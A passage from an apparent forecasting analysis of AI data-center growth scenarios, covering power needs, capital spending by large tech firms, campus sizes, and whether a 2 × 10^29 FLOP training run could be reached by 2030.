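Even a constant pace would be difficult to sustain. Turbine and engine makers would have to complete their expansions, and developers would have to generate much of their own power or cut their demand at peak times. The data centers, including chips, would cost about $6.4 trillion over the four years. Epoch AI found in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so the companies would need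 to borrow much of the money or earn a lot more from AI. At the same price, the $4 trillion in the IEA's report would pay for power growth of roughly 1.4x a year, slightly below the middle case.

In the slow case, the industry adds about 16 GW a year, less than the 24 GW planned for 2027 at 40 campuses already in advanced construction. Construction would have to fall sharply after 2027. A shortage of grid power could cause this, but so could a shortage of chips or a loss of investor confidence. The largest site would have 2.3 GW in 2030, a size that Microsoft plans to reach in Wisconsin in 2028.

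If today's largest training run is still the size of Grok 4's, and the largest run keeps taking the same share of all AI compute, it falls short of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in every case. It reaches 5 × 10^28 in the fast case, 10^28 in the middle case and about 4 × 10^27 in the slow one. But the 6 GW needed for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be only 2 percent of all AI power in the middle case and 5 percent in the slow case. A developer could assemble that much by linking several sites if it thought the run was worth more than any other use of the power.
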